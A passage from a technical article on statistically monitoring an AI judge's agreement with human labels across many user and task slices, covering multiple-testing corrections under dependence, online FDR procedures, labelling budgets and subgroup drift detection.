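| Legal questions from new users | 200 | 0.700 | 0.00000006 |
| All legal questions | 2,000 | 0.835 | 0.03 |
| All new users | 10,000 | 0.847 | 0.20 |

At an uncorrected level of 0.05, the test on the intersection almost certainly raises an alarm, the test on the task type has a probability of about 0.6 of doing so, and the test on the user group about 0.2. One local problem can therefore look like two or three. Chance errors spread in the same way, because even if nothing has degraded, the result for an intersection is correlated with the results for its task type (0.32) and its user group (0.14).

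Comparisons that use the same baseline are correlated even when their slices share no answers. If the team estimates one baseline for the whole service, any error in it shifts all 500 comparisons in the same direction. The correlation between slices is the same as between weeks that reuse a baseline, which is 0.09 when the baseline is estimated from 2,000 answers.

The shared judge also links all the slices, and so do the people who label the answers. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) gives the example of holidays and weekends, which can affect all the data collected at the same time. In a drift monitor, the labellers might be slightly stricter one week, which would lower measured agreement in every slice even if the judge hadn't changed. If such effects have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the correlation between slices is about 0.14. These effects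 also make the individual p-values wrong, because the binomial test allows only for sampling error. The chance of a false alarm at the weekly Bonferroni level roughly triples, and a correction for dependence between slices can't fix this.

### Five hundred alarms from one cause

Suppose an update lowers the judge's agreement with humans from 0.85 to 0.70 in every slice. Benjamini-Hochberg then flags nearly all 500 slices. The null hypothesis determines whether these count as 500 true discoveries or one.

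| Null hypothesis | Number of tests | Status after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in this slice is at least 0.85 | 500 | All false, so 500 true discoveries |
| Agreement over the whole service is at least 0.85 | 1 | False, so one true discovery |
| This slice has not fallen further than the service average | 500 | All true, so any alarm is false |

The false discovery proportion for the 500 alarms is therefore 0 under the first null hypothesis. It is 1 if the team reads the same alarms as 500 local problems, because that reading is a claim about the third null hypothesis. A tolerance can also change which alarms are false. With a tolerance of 0.02, the earlier fall among new users makes an alarm for that intersection true, but an alarm for all legal questions would be false because agreement across all of them is still above 0.83.

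Counting the decline as one discovery is more useful for deciding what to repair. The first null hypothesis is still right for deciding whose scores to distrust, since every user group really is getting worse judgements. A team can test the service average first and then test each slice against that average. If one slice fell to 0.55 while the others fell to 0.70, its p-value in the second test would be below 0.00001, so it would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction. Using the second test alone would be dangerous because it can't detect a decline that affects all slices equally. Anchor items, as in Li's design, can help show whether the judge caused such a decline.

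Statisticians have a related disagreement about *theoretical* and *empirical* null distributions. A theoretical null comes from a model of a single test, such as the binomial distribution with agreement 0.85. An empirical null is the actual distribution of the healthy slices' results that week, including any shift they shared. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, prove that if a team knew the empirical null exactly, it could keep the false discovery proportion itself, not just its average, at or below $\alpha$ under any dependence between tests.

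In practice the team has to estimate the empirical null. The method Zheng and colleagues propose needs at least three test statistics for each hypothesis, which a team could get by splitting its data. The method controls the proportion only in the limit of many tests, and it has to separate healthy slices from degraded ones by their results. If all 500 results shift together, the team can't tell from the results alone whether healthy slices had an unlucky week or every slice degraded.

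### Why positive dependence preserves the average

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the FDR under *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS means that a smaller p-value in a healthy slice never makes small p-values elsewhere less likely. More exactly, it means that for every healthy slice $i$ and every event that remains true when p-values increase, such as "at most ten alarms", the probability of the event given $p_i \le x$ never decreases as $x$ grows.

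The proof again looks at one healthy slice at a time. Its expected contribution to the FDR is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m} \frac{1}{r}\,P\left(p_i \le \frac{\alpha r}{m},\ R = r\right) \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} P\left(R = r \,\Big|\, p_i \le \frac{\alpha r}{m}\right).$$

Each probability on the right is the difference between the probabilities of $R \le r$ and $R \le r-1$ under the same condition. PRDS implies that

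$$P\left(R \le r-1 \,\Big|\, p_i \le \frac{\alpha r}{m}\right) \ge P\left(R \le r-1 \,\Big|\, p_i \le \frac{\alpha (r-1)}{m}\right).$$

Replacing the left side with the smaller right side makes neighbouring terms cancel, so the sum is at most 1. The slice therefore contributes at most $\alpha/m$, exactly as under independence. When chance makes one healthy slice look bad, it tends to make other slices look bad too, so the report gets longer and each false alarm makes up a smaller share of it.

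For normally distributed results, one-sided tests satisfy PRDS if no correlation is negative. The running example approximately meets this condition because it tests only for falls in agreement, and shared answers, baselines and labellers all move results in the same direction.

### The same average with much worse weeks

Suppose all 500 slices are healthy and Benjamini-Hochberg runs at 0.05. If the slices are independent, about 5% of weeks have an alarm, usually just one, and the average is about 0.055 false alarms a week. Suppose instead that a common shift makes all 500 p-values equal. The procedure then flags every slice if that p-value is at most 0.05, and none otherwise. The FDR is 0.05 in both cases, but the average rises to 25 false alarms a week, because all 500 slices are flagged in about one week out of 20.

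A partial common shift gives a less extreme version. Let each healthy slice's result be

$$z_i = \sqrt{0.5}\,W + \sqrt{0.5}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $W$ is the same for all slices in a given week, $\varepsilon_i$ is separate for each slice, and both are standard normal. High values make a slice look worse, and the correlation between any two slices is 0.5. For a given $W$, we can calculate the distribution of the 500 p-values and find where it crosses the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds.

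| Common shift $W$ | Frequency of a shift at least this large | Healthy slices flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 week in 44 | Usually none |
| 2.5 | 1 week in 160 | About 130 |
| 3.0 | 1 week in 740 | About 330 |

A team could run this monitor for two years without trouble and then get more than a hundred false alarms in one week. The team would probably conclude that the judge had broken.

Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, simulated 22,283 tests, a tenth of them with real effects, at a target FDR of 0.1. In one simulation, the correlations came from a model with three common factors, fitted to gene data from a muscular dystrophy study. In others, tests were correlated only within separate blocks of about 100. The FDR stayed below 0.1 in every simulation. With the blocks, the false discovery proportion usually stayed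 close to 0.1, even at a correlation of 0.5 within each block. With the common factors, it was occasionally far above its average, which Kluger and Owen call "bursty" behaviour.

Overlap between a task type and its intersections resembles block correlation, while a shared judge or labelling team resembles a common factor. A shared judge or team is therefore the greater concern, especially since Kluger and Owen find that bursts of false discoveries are worst when few null hypotheses are false. They suggest estimating the common factors and subtracting them before running Benjamini-Hochberg. In the running example, this would be close to testing each slice against the service average, and it would also hide a real service-wide decline.

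Even a weak common shift limits how well chance errors average out. *On the false discovery proportion convergence under Gaussian equi-correlation* (2010) shows that with $m$ tests and a small correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the typical gap between the false discovery proportion and the FDR shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\min(m, 1/\rho)}$. At a correlation of 0.02, the proportion therefore stays about as close to the FDR with 500 slices as it would with 50 independent ones. Bounds on the proportion itself, rather than on its average, would address the problem directly, but many of them require independence. Those in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018) require it too, and would have to be more conservative under strong correlation.

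### Two-sided tests and negative correlation

A team that wants to detect both harsher and more lenient scoring needs two-sided tests, for which positive correlations don't guarantee PRDS. Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed its target FDR on correlated two-sided normal tests, contrary to what statisticians long believed. Dobriban (2026) showed this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, with a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro produced and he checked. In it, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and a common factor moves the results without real effects one way and the results with real effects the other. At a target of 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 when the number of tests is large enough.

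That excess is tiny, but other constructions produce larger ones. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, shows that at a target of 0.05 the worst-case FDR is at least 0.063 for two-sided tests, and at least 0.081 for one-sided tests if healthy and degraded slices are negatively correlated. Comparing each slice with all the others creates negative correlations, but with 500 equal slices they are only about −0.002. Lei's examples are built to be adversarial, and an FDR of 0.063 instead of 0.05 would matter less to most teams than a poor baseline.

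These are lower bounds on the worst case. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proves an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of tests, but only if correlations fade as tests get further apart in some ordering. Correlations created by a shared judge don't fade. Even where the bound applies, it is around 15 times the target in the paper's calculated examples with a target of 0.05 and every null hypothesis true. For 500 tests, the older bound by Benjamini and Yekutieli is tighter.

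### Corrections that hold under any dependence

That older bound says that under any dependence at all, the FDR of Benjamini-Hochberg is at most $\alpha$ times

$$H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m.$$

The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* procedure therefore divides the target level by $H_m$ and then runs Benjamini-Hochberg. For 500 tests, $H_m$ is about 6.8, so a target of 0.05 becomes a working level of 0.0074. Benjamini-Hochberg does reach the bound under some distributions, but Shang and Guo note that the known ones are far from normal and that the procedure rarely performs this badly in practice.

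When few slices have degraded, Bonferroni is the better choice. The Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold at rank *r* is about 0.0000147*r*, which first exceeds Bonferroni's 0.0001 at rank 7. If Benjamini-Yekutieli flags six slices or fewer, Bonferroni flags all of them too. Both methods' guarantees hold however the slices depend on one another, but Bonferroni's is stronger.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, propose *e-BH*, which applies the e-d-BH rule to e-values instead of e-detectors. For 500 slices, the threshold at rank *k* is 10,000/*k*. This is the same as running Benjamini-Hochberg on the p-values $1/e$, but it needs no correction for dependence. The earlier proof for e-d-BH also applies here because a healthy slice's e-value averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$ however the slices are related.

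Using e-BH lowers power. Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, trace much of this loss to the step that bounds a false alarm's share of the report by a multiple of its e-value. That step loses nothing only if every e-value is either zero or exactly at the threshold, so evidence beyond the threshold is wasted. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) likewise reports that the FDR of e-BH is often much lower than its target.

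The table compares the procedures in one week of the earlier example, where agreement falls from 0.85 to 0.75 in 100 of 500 independent slices. The e-values come from the betting scheme described earlier, with stakes chosen to suit a particular fall in agreement.

| Procedure | Dependence allowed | Degraded slices detected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Independent or PRDS | About 89 |
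| Benjamini-Yekutieli | Any | About 70 |
| E-BH, stakes for a fall to 0.75 | Any | About 66 |
| E-BH, stakes for a fall to 0.80 | Any | About 50 |
| Bonferroni | Any | About 46 |

For a single week, e-BH has no advantage over Benjamini-Yekutieli, even with the ideal stake. It gains an advantage when a team multiplies e-values from successive weeks.

### LORD and SAFFRON under local dependence

As with alpha-investing, dependence on past results can raise a healthy slice's false alarm probability above the level of its test. Fisher (2022), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, proves that both procedures control the FDR without full independence under three conditions:

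- Each healthy p-value is still valid given the information that set its level.
- The p-values satisfy a version of PRDS that also takes this information into account.
- A smaller p-value never reduces the total number of alarms.

A team can largely meet the first condition by setting all of a week's levels before the week begins, using only data from earlier weeks. Slices may then depend on each other within a week as long as the weeks are independent, which is what "local" dependence means here. The mFDR guarantee needs only the first condition, so it allows any dependence within a week, but the FDR guarantee also needs that dependence to be positive. A rolling window or a baseline reused across weeks would break the first condition.

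Fisher gives a simple version of LORD for this purpose. Before a week with *n* tests, the level for each is

$$\alpha_t = \left(\alpha \max(R, 1) - S\right)\frac{\pi}{n},$$

where $R$ is the number of alarms so far, $S$ is the sum of all levels already used, and $\pi$ is the share of the remaining budget to spend this week. In simulations with 500 tests in blocks of up to 50, and correlations of 0.3 or 0.6 within each block, LORD and SAFFRON kept the FDR within its target in every scenario.

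The guarantee covers dates fixed in advance and some stopping rules, such as stopping after a set number of alarms, but not all times at once. It also doesn't prevent a single shared cause from inflating the budget. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\pi = 0.1$, each of 500 slices gets a level of 0.00001 in the first week. If the update that lowers agreement to 0.70 arrives that week, about 420 slices raise alarms. The next week's level is then about 0.004, or 40 times the weekly Bonferroni level. If the team has rolled back the judge by then, it can expect about two false alarms that week.

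### e-LOND and its improvements

When the dependence is unknown or extends across weeks, Fisher's conditions may fail. Xu and Ramdas propose *e-LOND* for this case. It gives test number *t* the level

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1),$$

where the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to at most 1 and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of earlier alarms. The test raises an alarm if its e-value is at least $1/\alpha_t$. The FDR is then at most $\alpha$ after any number of tests, whatever the dependence. The corresponding procedure for p-values, r-LOND, has to divide its levels by the harmonic number $H_t$, which reaches about 10.7 after a year of 26,000 tests. In simulations by Xu and Ramdas, e-LOND was more powerful than r-LOND.

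The power of e-LOND can still be low in absolute terms. If the weights are equal over a year of tests, the first alarm requires an e-value of 520,000. When each e-value uses one week's answers and the stakes are tuned to the size of the fall, e-LOND has a probability of about 0.6 each week of detecting a collapse to 0.70 in a given slice, compared with about 0.75 for Bonferroni over the year's tests. It has practically no chance of detecting a fall to 0.80.

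*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) presents two improved versions of both procedures. These versions control a stricter error rate, SupFDR, which is the expected value of the highest false discovery proportion ever reached. Controlling SupFDR also limits the FDR at every stopping time, including the first alarm.

- *Closed e-LOND* checks every possible set of true null hypotheses and uses the highest level that is safe for all of them. The work for each decision grows with the square of the number of tests so far. At 3,000 tests, a run took on the order of an hour.
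- *Donation e-LOND* passes unused evidence from earlier tests to the next one. It stayed within milliseconds in the same comparison, so it is the more practical choice for 26,000 tests a year.

The closed and donation versions of e-LOND always use levels at least as high as those of e-LOND itself, provided the closed version's weights never increase. On New York taxi data, e-LOND made 8 detections inside periods people had marked as anomalous, the closed version made 10 and the donation version made 16. These counts are weak evidence of accuracy because they leave out alarms outside the marked periods and the marking is incomplete.

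The donation version multiplies the e-LOND level by

$$\frac{1}{1 - \min\left(\alpha\,(R_{t-1}+1)\,\bar W_t,\ 1\right)},$$

where $\bar W_t$ is the amount of evidence available to donate and never exceeds 1. Before the first alarm, the factor is therefore at most 1/0.95, a gain of about 5%. For a monitor with long quiet periods, this hardly helps.

After many alarms the factor can become infinite, and the next slice raises an alarm regardless of its data. Suppose a judge update produces 500 alarms with ample evidence in the first week, and the weights are $1/(t(t+1))$. By the formula, donation e-LOND would flag the next 26 slices even if their e-values were zero. The guarantee would still hold, since 26 false alarms out of 526 is just under 5%. A team can avoid this by treating a service-wide fall as a single hypothesis with its own test and keeping the 500 alarms out of the budget for later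 slices.

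## How missed degradation grows with the number of slices

So far, every weekly calculation has used 200 human labels per slice, which comes to 100,000 a week for 500 slices. A team with a smaller labeling budget has to give each slice fewer labels as it adds slices. Finer slicing then makes degradation easier to miss, both because the alarm threshold is stricter and because each test has fewer labels. The second effect is usually much larger.

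### How many labels one slice needs

To find the number of labels *n* that gives 80% power against a fall in agreement from 0.85 to 0.80, treat the observed agreement as roughly normal and the baseline as known. A test at level $\alpha$ raises an alarm when the observed agreement is at or below

$$0.85 - z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{n}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. If agreement has really fallen to 0.80, the test has 80% power when this cutoff lies 0.84 standard errors above 0.80:

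$$0.80 + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{n}}.$$

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20}}{0.05}\right)^2.$$

This is the one-sided formula from *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. The page also gives a correction for counts being whole numbers, which would add 1/0.05 = 20 labels to each result. The table omits this correction and uses the Bonferroni level for each number of slices.

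| Slices | Level for each test | Labels per slice | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 342 | 342 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 632 | 6,320 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 914 | 91,400 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 1,109 | 554,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 1,192 | 1,192,000 |

Going from one slice to 1,000 multiplies the total number of labels needed by about 3,500. The stricter threshold accounts for a factor of 3.5, and labeling a separate sample for each slice accounts for the remaining factor of 1,000.

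The number of labels needed per slice, *n*, grows slowly with the number of slices because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$. To test *K* slices at level $\alpha/K$, $z^2$ only has to reach about $2\ln(K/\alpha)$, and *n* grows roughly in line with $z^2$. Each tenfold increase in slices therefore adds a similar number of labels per slice, here between 278 and 290.

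Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, found the same pattern for two-sided tests. At 80% power, going from one test to ten requires 70% more data, but going from one million to ten million requires only 13% more. They call this reassuring, and it is for genetics, where a study can test a million variants in the same group of people. Slices that don't overlap each need their own data. For example, a label on a legal question gives no direct information about the judge's accuracy on coding questions.

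### A budget of 20,000 labels a week

Suppose the team can collect 20,000 labels a week and divides them equally among either the 10 user groups, the 50 task types, or all 500 intersections. The next table gives the weekly power to detect a fall to 0.80 that affects a whole slice, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Slices | Labels per slice | Power, uncorrected at 0.05 | Power, Bonferroni |
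|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 50 | 400 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.001 |

Dropping the Bonferroni correction wouldn't fix this monitor. With 500 slices and no correction, the team would still miss 84% of degraded slices each week and get about 15 false alarms.

The normal approximation overstates power for samples this small. It gives 25% uncorrected and 0.6% under Bonferroni, while the exact figures are 16% and 0.1%. Part of the difference arises because the number of matches is a whole number, so the false alarm probability usually can't equal the chosen level exactly. With 40 labels, an alarm at 30 or fewer matches would have a false alarm probability of 6.7%, which is above that level, so the threshold has to be 29 or fewer, where the probability is only 3.0%. Under Bonferroni, an alarm requires 23 or fewer matches.

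With 40 labels per slice, a Bonferroni test reliably detects only very large falls in agreement. Its power against a fall to 0.70 is only 6%, compared with 93% when each slice has 200 labels. The test reaches 80% power only when agreement falls to about 0.52, which is barely better than chance if humans pass half of the answers.

Equal division also gives part of the false-alarm budget to slices too small to use it. If the team labels a random sample of all traffic, a slice with 0.02% of the traffic gets about four labels a week. Even if the judge gets all four wrong, the p-value is $0.15^4$, or about 0.0005. That is above the Bonferroni level of 0.0001, so the slice can never raise an alarm.

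Combining data across weeks helps, as with the e-detectors described earlier, but e-detectors also slow down when labels are scarce. With 40 labels per slice instead of 200, evidence of a fall to 0.80 builds up a fifth as fast, so the typical delay for a single slice grows from 6.6 weeks to about 33.

### Benjamini-Hochberg with few labels

The cutoff of Benjamini-Hochberg depends on the share of slices that have drifted, and hardly at all on their number. With many independent slices, a cutoff *t* flags a share *t* of the healthy slices. If the team wants 80% power, it must also flag 0.8 of the degraded ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of slices that have degraded. Benjamini-Hochberg then settles at the cutoff for which

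$$t = \alpha\left[(1-\pi)\,t + 0.8\,\pi\right].$$

*The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* calculates power for brain scans from an equation of this kind. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff is about 0.0004 if 1% of slices have drifted and 0.008 if 20% have. The sample-size formula then gives about 935 and 568 labels per slice, respectively, compared with 342 for a single test and 1,109 for Bonferroni with 500 slices. With 10,000 slices, Bonferroni would need 1,466, while the Benjamini-Hochberg numbers would stay about the same.

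That advantage requires enough labels for most degraded slices to produce small p-values, and with 40 labels each, they often don't. The table below shows the share of degraded slices that each method detects in one week.

| Slices drifted | Agreement after the fall | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 0.80 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 (20%) | 0.80 | 16% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
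| 5 (1%) | 0.70 | 69% | 9% | 6% |
| 100 (20%) | 0.70 | 69% | 37% | 6% |

Benjamini-Hochberg raises its cutoff only when several slices have very small p-values. Even when 100 slices have degraded, a fall to 0.80 produces almost no p-values that small, so the cutoff stays close to the Bonferroni level. Only the last row has both enough degraded slices and a large enough fall.

All these figures describe what the US research organisation MDRC calls individual power, the probability of detecting one particular effect. In *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes*, MDRC points out that power can be defined in other ways when a study runs many tests. A team might care about the probability of flagging at least one degraded slice. With 100 slices at 0.70, Bonferroni does so in 99.9% of weeks but misses about 94 of the slices each time, so the team would know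 that something had broken but would badly underestimate how much.

### What happens without slices

A single test on all traffic uses 20,000 labels and needs no correction for multiple testing, but it dilutes any fall confined to a few slices. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the fall, so diluting a fall to half its size quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

In the running example, a fall of 0.05 in one slice lowers overall agreement by only 0.0001. By the formula above, a test on the overall figure would need about 79 million labels to detect that drop with 80% power. Testing every slice separately with Bonferroni needs 554,500 labels in total, about 1/140 as many, even with the stricter threshold.

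Even a total failure in one slice can go undetected in the overall average. If the judge disagreed with humans on every answer in one slice, overall agreement would fall by 0.0017. The standard error of the overall figure is about 0.0025, so an uncorrected test would detect the failure in only about 17% of weeks. Within the slice, none of the 40 human labels would match the judge's, which would raise an alarm under any of the procedures in the table.

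When drift is mild and widespread, however, a test on overall agreement does better than the slice tests, as with the global alarms described earlier. If agreement falls by 0.05 in about 63 of the 500 slices, the overall test has 80% power in a single week. Bonferroni would flag one of those 63 slices about once every 16 weeks. The overall test reuses labels the team already has, so it makes sense to run it alongside the slice tests.

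### Monitoring 192,099 subgroups at once

Li's simulation of a drop in one topic showed how dilution makes such drops harder to detect in judge scores. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, measured this effect on a much larger scale for ordinary classifiers. Their tool, DriftInspector, lists every combination of attributes that covers at least 1% of the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. It produced 192,099 subgroups from 48,842 census records and 26,597 from 205,599 photographs of faces.

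They divided the test data into 30 batches and left the first ten unchanged. Over the next ten, they gradually introduced drift into one randomly chosen subgroup by flipping labels in the census data or blurring the photographs. The drift stayed at its full level in the last ten batches. DriftInspector compared each subgroup's accuracy in five early batches with its accuracy in five late ones, and raised an alarm if any subgroup's t-statistic exceeded 5. They also did an equal number of runs without drift.

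The table compares DriftInspector with three of the seven detectors that monitored only overall performance. The figures are averages over drifting subgroups of many sizes.

| Detector | Missed drift, census | False alarms, census | Missed drift, faces | False alarms, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 0% | 24.3% | 0% |
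| Page–Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |

On the census data, all the methods in the main comparison performed almost perfectly when the drifting subgroup made up around 10% of the data or more. DriftInspector's advantage came from smaller subgroups, as expected from dilution.

The 192,099 tests produced so few false alarms without a formal correction because a cutoff of 5 is already very strict. If the t-statistics are roughly normal, a healthy subgroup exceeds it with a probability of about 0.0000006, so 192,099 healthy subgroups would produce about 0.11 false alarms on average. A Bonferroni correction at 0.05 would have set the cutoff only slightly higher, at about 5.15. The subgroups also overlap heavily, so their false alarms probably cluster in a few runs, which lowers the share of runs with at least one.

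Overlap also reduces the labelling needed. Each labelled record counts in every subgroup that contains it, so the number of labels doesn't have to grow with the number of subgroups. But overlap makes the report ambiguous. In one run, Giobergia and colleagues blurred photographs in a subgroup that made up 7.5% of the test images. That subgroup ranked only 17th by t-statistic, and many of those ranked above it were smaller groups inside it.

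The study's low miss rates don't apply to a fall of five percentage points. The injected drift was often severe, and in the run with the blurred photographs, the target subgroup's accuracy fell by 62 points. Five batches of census data contain about 4,070 labelled records, so a subgroup just above the 1% minimum has about 41. If its initial accuracy were 0.85, that accuracy would need to fall by nearly 50 points to pass the cutoff.

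The cutoff of 5 also came from experience with the same data. Giobergia and colleagues show that it was close to the best value for small subgroups in the census records. On a synthetic dataset of noisy digital displays where drift affected everything, DriftInspector had a false alarm rate of 45% and missed 56% of the drift, though it made no errors on two other synthetic datasets.

One example used natural drift in emails from the energy company Enron. A spam filter trained on the earliest third of the emails kept a steady overall false positive rate on later ones. But among emails that contained "date" or "schedule", the rate rose from about zero to more than 0.8. The company had started sending automated internal messages with those words, and the filter marked them as spam.

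### Drift that cuts across the slices

The Enron team would have missed this problem if it had sliced emails by department, because the affected messages shared a word but not necessarily a sender. A judge monitor with slices chosen in advance can miss problems in the same way. Suppose the judge starts to misread answers that contain tables. Such answers make up 1% of traffic, spread evenly over all 500 slices, and agreement on them falls from 0.85 to 0.55.

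Agreement then falls by 0.003 in every slice, which no test on 40 labels could detect. The overall figure also falls by 0.003, and an uncorrected test on it would raise an alarm in about a third of weeks. About 200 of the 20,000 labels are for answers with tables. If the team had made those answers a slice, it would almost certainly have seen the fall in the first week.

Partial overlap has a milder effect. If half of a slice's answers are affected, its agreement falls by half as much. A single uncorrected test needs about 342 labels to detect a fall of 0.05 and about 1,317 to detect a fall of 0.025.

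Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, list this dependence on overlap as a drawback of monitoring predefined subgroups. They simulated a hospital model that predicts which patients will need readmission, and made its predictions worse for all patients, for a known subgroup of 40%, or for a group of 35% that didn't match the monitored subgroups. Whether overall or subgroup monitoring was more powerful depended on how widespread the problem was and whether it stayed within a known subgroup.

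A third method, which checked whether the model's predicted risks were too extreme, was consistently the most powerful of those that allowed for the model's effect on treatment. It used the same subgroups as the second method, so finer slicing can't explain its greater power, and the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of slices.

Adding a few overlapping slices as a precaution takes little extra labeling. If the team adds 100 slices based on properties such as answer length, language or the presence of a table, it can reuse the labels it already has. The Bonferroni level tightens from 0.05/500 to 0.05/600, which raises the number of labels needed per slice by about 2%. But the team still has to think of the relevant property, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

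*An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) describes a method meant to avoid labelling every combination. The method measures accuracy in a few subgroups, fits a statistical model that predicts accuracy in the rest, and uses the model to choose the next subgroup to label. It found the worst subgroup after about 100 subgroup measurements on census data and 50 to 70 on bicycle rental data. Random and exhaustive search took much longer.

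At 200 labels each, 100 measurements would use exactly the weekly budget of 20,000. But the method searches for the slice with the worst performance, which may have been bad all along. To find a slice that has changed, the team could instead search for the largest fall below the baseline. It would then need fresh labels to confirm the result, because the worst of 100 noisy measurements tends to look worse than it is.

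### Stretching human labels with a second judge

A cheap judge can score every answer in a slice, including those that no person has labelled. *Prediction-powered* estimation uses these scores to make the estimate more precise and uses the human labels to correct their errors. In the running example, let $y_i$ be 1 if the monitored judge matches the human label on answer *i*, and let $f_i$ be 1 if it matches a second, cheaper judge. Both judges score *M* answers, and people label a random *n* of them. The estimate of agreement with humans is

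$$\hat a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the agreement between the two judges. The second estimates how far that differs from agreement with humans, so it corrects for a steady bias. For example, if the second judge always makes the first term 0.05 too high, the second term removes the 0.05.

The gain depends on how well $f$ predicts $y$. If the team scales $f$ by the best constant, the estimate is as precise as one based on

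$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/M)}$$

human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $y$ and $f$. The next table shows what 40 labels are worth when the number of scored answers is unlimited. It assumes simple pass-or-fail verdicts and a monitored judge that matches humans on 85% of answers.

| Second judge | Correlation $\rho$ | Value of 40 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matches humans on 90%, with independent errors | 0.69 | 76 |
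| Matches humans on 85%, with independent errors | 0.57 | 60 |
| Matches humans on 88%, but repeats half of the monitored judge's errors | 0.49 | 53 |
| Identical to the monitored judge | 0 | 40 |

The third judge is more accurate than the second but less useful, because it tends to approve the mistakes the team wants to find. A judge identical to the monitored one always agrees with it and so adds nothing. When choosing a second judge, a team should look for one that is accurate and makes different errors from the monitored judge, perhaps one from another developer.

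*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of estimate to repeated checks. The monitor computes a lower bound on a model's average error that stays valid however often the team checks it. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a tolerance.

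GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tests an implementation of this method on 250 simulated streams per condition. Each stream has 100 batches of 160 answers, with 40 human labels per batch. The method detected sudden increases of 0.125 to 0.225 in the error rate faster and more reliably than a monitor using only the human labels, and false alarms stayed well within the budget.

In the simulation, the cheap scores have a correlation of 0.85 with the truth both before and after the change. By the formula above, 40 labels and 160 scores are then as informative as about 87 labels. In the running example, a second judge with independent errors would have to match humans about 96% of the time to reach that correlation. Even with unlimited scores at that correlation, 40 labels would be only as informative as 144. By the normal approximation, the power of a Bonferroni test against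 a fall to 0.80 would rise from 0.6% to about 3%.

Judges whose accuracy varies between slices need more care. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that treating a judge's verdicts as the truth can make evaluations biased or unstable, especially when the judge's performance is uneven. The paper's method includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between parts of the data.

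A team with 40 labels per slice can miss degradation in a single slice if it estimates the correction term once, from all 20,000 labels, and applies it everywhere. Suppose the monitored judge gets worse in one slice, and the second judge starts to make the same mistakes there. The two judges agree as often as before, so the first term of the estimate doesn't change. The shared correction changes by only 0.0001, because it averages over 500 slices. The estimate for the slice stays near 0.85, while the slice's true agreement is 0.80. A correction estimated from the slice's own labels would avoid this bias, but its precision would again depend on those 40 labels.

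## Costs, pooling and the case against correction

When labels are scarce, correcting for multiple tests can leave a monitor almost unable to detect moderate drift. Some statisticians regard such a loss of power as a reason not to correct at all. The epidemiologist Rothman (1990) made the best-known case against correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argued against it on different grounds and proposed an alternative in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. Both arguments apply partly to drift monitoring, but a team still has to decide which slices to investigate based on the consequences of false alarms and misses.

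### Rothman's two presumptions

Rothman argues that correction depends on two presumptions. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, restate them as follows:

- A "universal null hypothesis", under which none of the effects is real, is a reasonable description of the world.
- Nobody would want to investigate further something that chance could have caused.

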